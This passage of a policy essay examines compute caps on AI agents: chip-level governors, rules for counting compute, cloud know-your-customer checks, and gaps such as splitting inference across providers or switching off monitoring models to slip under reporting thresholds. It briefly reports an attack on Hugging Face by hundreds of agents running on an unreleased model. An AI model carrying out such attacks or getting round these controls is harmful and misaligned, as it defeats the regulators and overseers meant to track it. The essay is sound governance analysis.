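He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips, or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which together cost about $5 million. Under the example's assumptions, that much compute could run 100,000 instances. McKinsey's 25,000 agents, running constantly, would use a quarter of it.

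Aguirre proposes that the chips help enforce the limits. A chip could contain a secret key and work only while it had permission from a "governor", which might be the manufacturer or a public agency. Permission could cover a fixed amount of computing, like credit on a prepaid phone. If a cluster ran at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and each permission covered 10²² FLOP, its owner would need a new permission every 2.8 hours. Chips could also be made to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

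The governor could check roughly where a chip was by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre says only a handful of companies would need to cooperate, because so few design and make advanced chips. Under his full plan, chip owners would report their chip use to an international agency, which could lower the caps as AI became more efficient.

It is less clear what the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s covers. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate for a series of outputs from an AI model as the computation that went into the next output, divided by the time since the last one. This includes every computation that could have changed that output. If ten million instances each run at 10¹³ FLOP/s for unrelated customers, none affects another's output, so each is counted separately and is far below the cap. But if they exchange messages, the computation behind each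 message counts towards every output it influences, so the group could reach the cap together.

On this reading, the cap itself determines which agents are counted together. It would combine the agents on a shared message board, as in the Hugging Face incident, without anyone having to decide whether they had the same goals or owner. However, tracing which messages influenced which outputs would be very hard. The *Appendixes* also offer a shortcut, which is to use the total speed of the computers running the model. That is easy to measure, but it would put ten million unrelated instances in one data centre at the cap. The two methods' totals can differ by a factor of ten million, and a company could lower its total under the second by moving half its instances to another cluster.

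### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many companies rent computing power from cloud providers, so a government could require those providers to count it. A provider would verify each customer's identity, as a bank does. It would then add up the customer's chip use and report anyone above a set level, without needing to see the customer's data. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the FLOP a customer used, but it doesn't show whether the chips were used to run agents, train a model or forecast the weather.

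A customer that rents a model instead of chips may not know how much compute it uses. The supplier's bill lists tokens, and converting them to FLOP requires the number of active parameters, which many developers keep secret. The supplier could list FLOP on the bill, but anyone who saw it could then divide by twice the number of tokens to estimate the model's active parameters. Suppliers could avoid this by reporting FLOP only to the regulator or by giving only a broad range.

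Checks by a single provider work better for training than for agents. Training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips, so a developer can't easily spread it over several cloud services. Inference is much easier to divide. A company that needs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for its agents could rent 4 × 10¹⁷ from each of three providers, and none would see a customer above Aguirre's reporting level. Ord expects this to make know-your-customer rules less effective as more companies can supply inference compute.

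The regulator could add the three amounts together if every provider reported all but its smallest customers under a common identifier. But a company can split compute among suppliers and legal entities as easily as any other unit of count, so compute needs the same aggregation rules.

A company that owns its chips has no provider to report it. For now, anyone who wants 10¹⁸ FLOP/s has to buy a lot of hardware, and the sellers could keep records. But Aguirre cites evidence that the cost of a given performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, hardware that costs $5 million would cost about $840,000 five years later, and many more companies could afford it. He acknowledges that the caps would in time apply to smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even to individual chips, and that people would object on privacy grounds.

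Better software would weaken a cap even if nobody evaded it. If the computing needed to run an agent of a given ability fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, as it did for image recognition, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would support about 156 million such agents after three years, up from ten million. The regulator could lower the cap, but companies that had bought chips based on the old one would resist.

Chips that report their own use would solve part of the verification problem. Aguirre says existing chips have the hardware for a first version, although long-term solutions would require new designs. But an owner who physically holds a chip has plenty of time to look for ways around its controls. Even an accurate meter shows only how much computing was done, so an inspector would still need other records to find out whose agents used it and what they did.

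### What a compute threshold would miss

The attack on Hugging Face shows how little computing a serious incident can take. At 10¹³ FLOP/s each, 700 agents use 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 1% of Aguirre's reporting level. Seven H100 chips could supply that at full speed, or 24 at 30% of full speed. The research model may be much larger than the one in the example, but even if it had a trillion active parameters and the agents read ten tokens for every one they wrote, the group would need only about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

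OpenAI as a whole uses far more computing than that and would have to report in any case. Its report would have revealed nothing about the attack, which used a tiny part of the total. A training threshold might not have helped much either. Ord points out that the EU's duties begin when a model goes on the market, and nearly all the attackers ran on an unreleased model. The Commission's guidelines do treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use essential to a service for customers, but a security test is unlikely to qualify.

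Counting compute also overstates the risk of some harmless activities. A film studio that generates video may use more compute in an afternoon than a bank's payment agents use in a month. An agent that spends five minutes stealing $60 million uses 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the same as an identical instance that spends five minutes summarising a report. Heim and Koessler's advice about training applies here as well. A regulator can treat a high total as a reason to ask a company what its agents are doing, but not as a measure of how dangerous they are, and a low total doesn't show that they are safe.

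Compute measures capacity well. If a government wants to know who could start a million agents tomorrow, the amount of hardware each company controls gives at least a rough upper limit, and a company can't reduce that limit by rearranging its software. The number of agents running today is a poor guide to how many a company could start.

A threshold on running compute could also discourage precautions. Suppose a company has a second model check everything its agents do, and the checks use half as much compute as the agents. If the agents use 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the checks would bring the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and the company could get back below the reporting level by turning them off. The Commission avoids a similar problem by excluding safety tests when it counts training compute. A rule on running compute could also exclude monitoring, although companies would then have a reason to describe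 ordinary work as monitoring.
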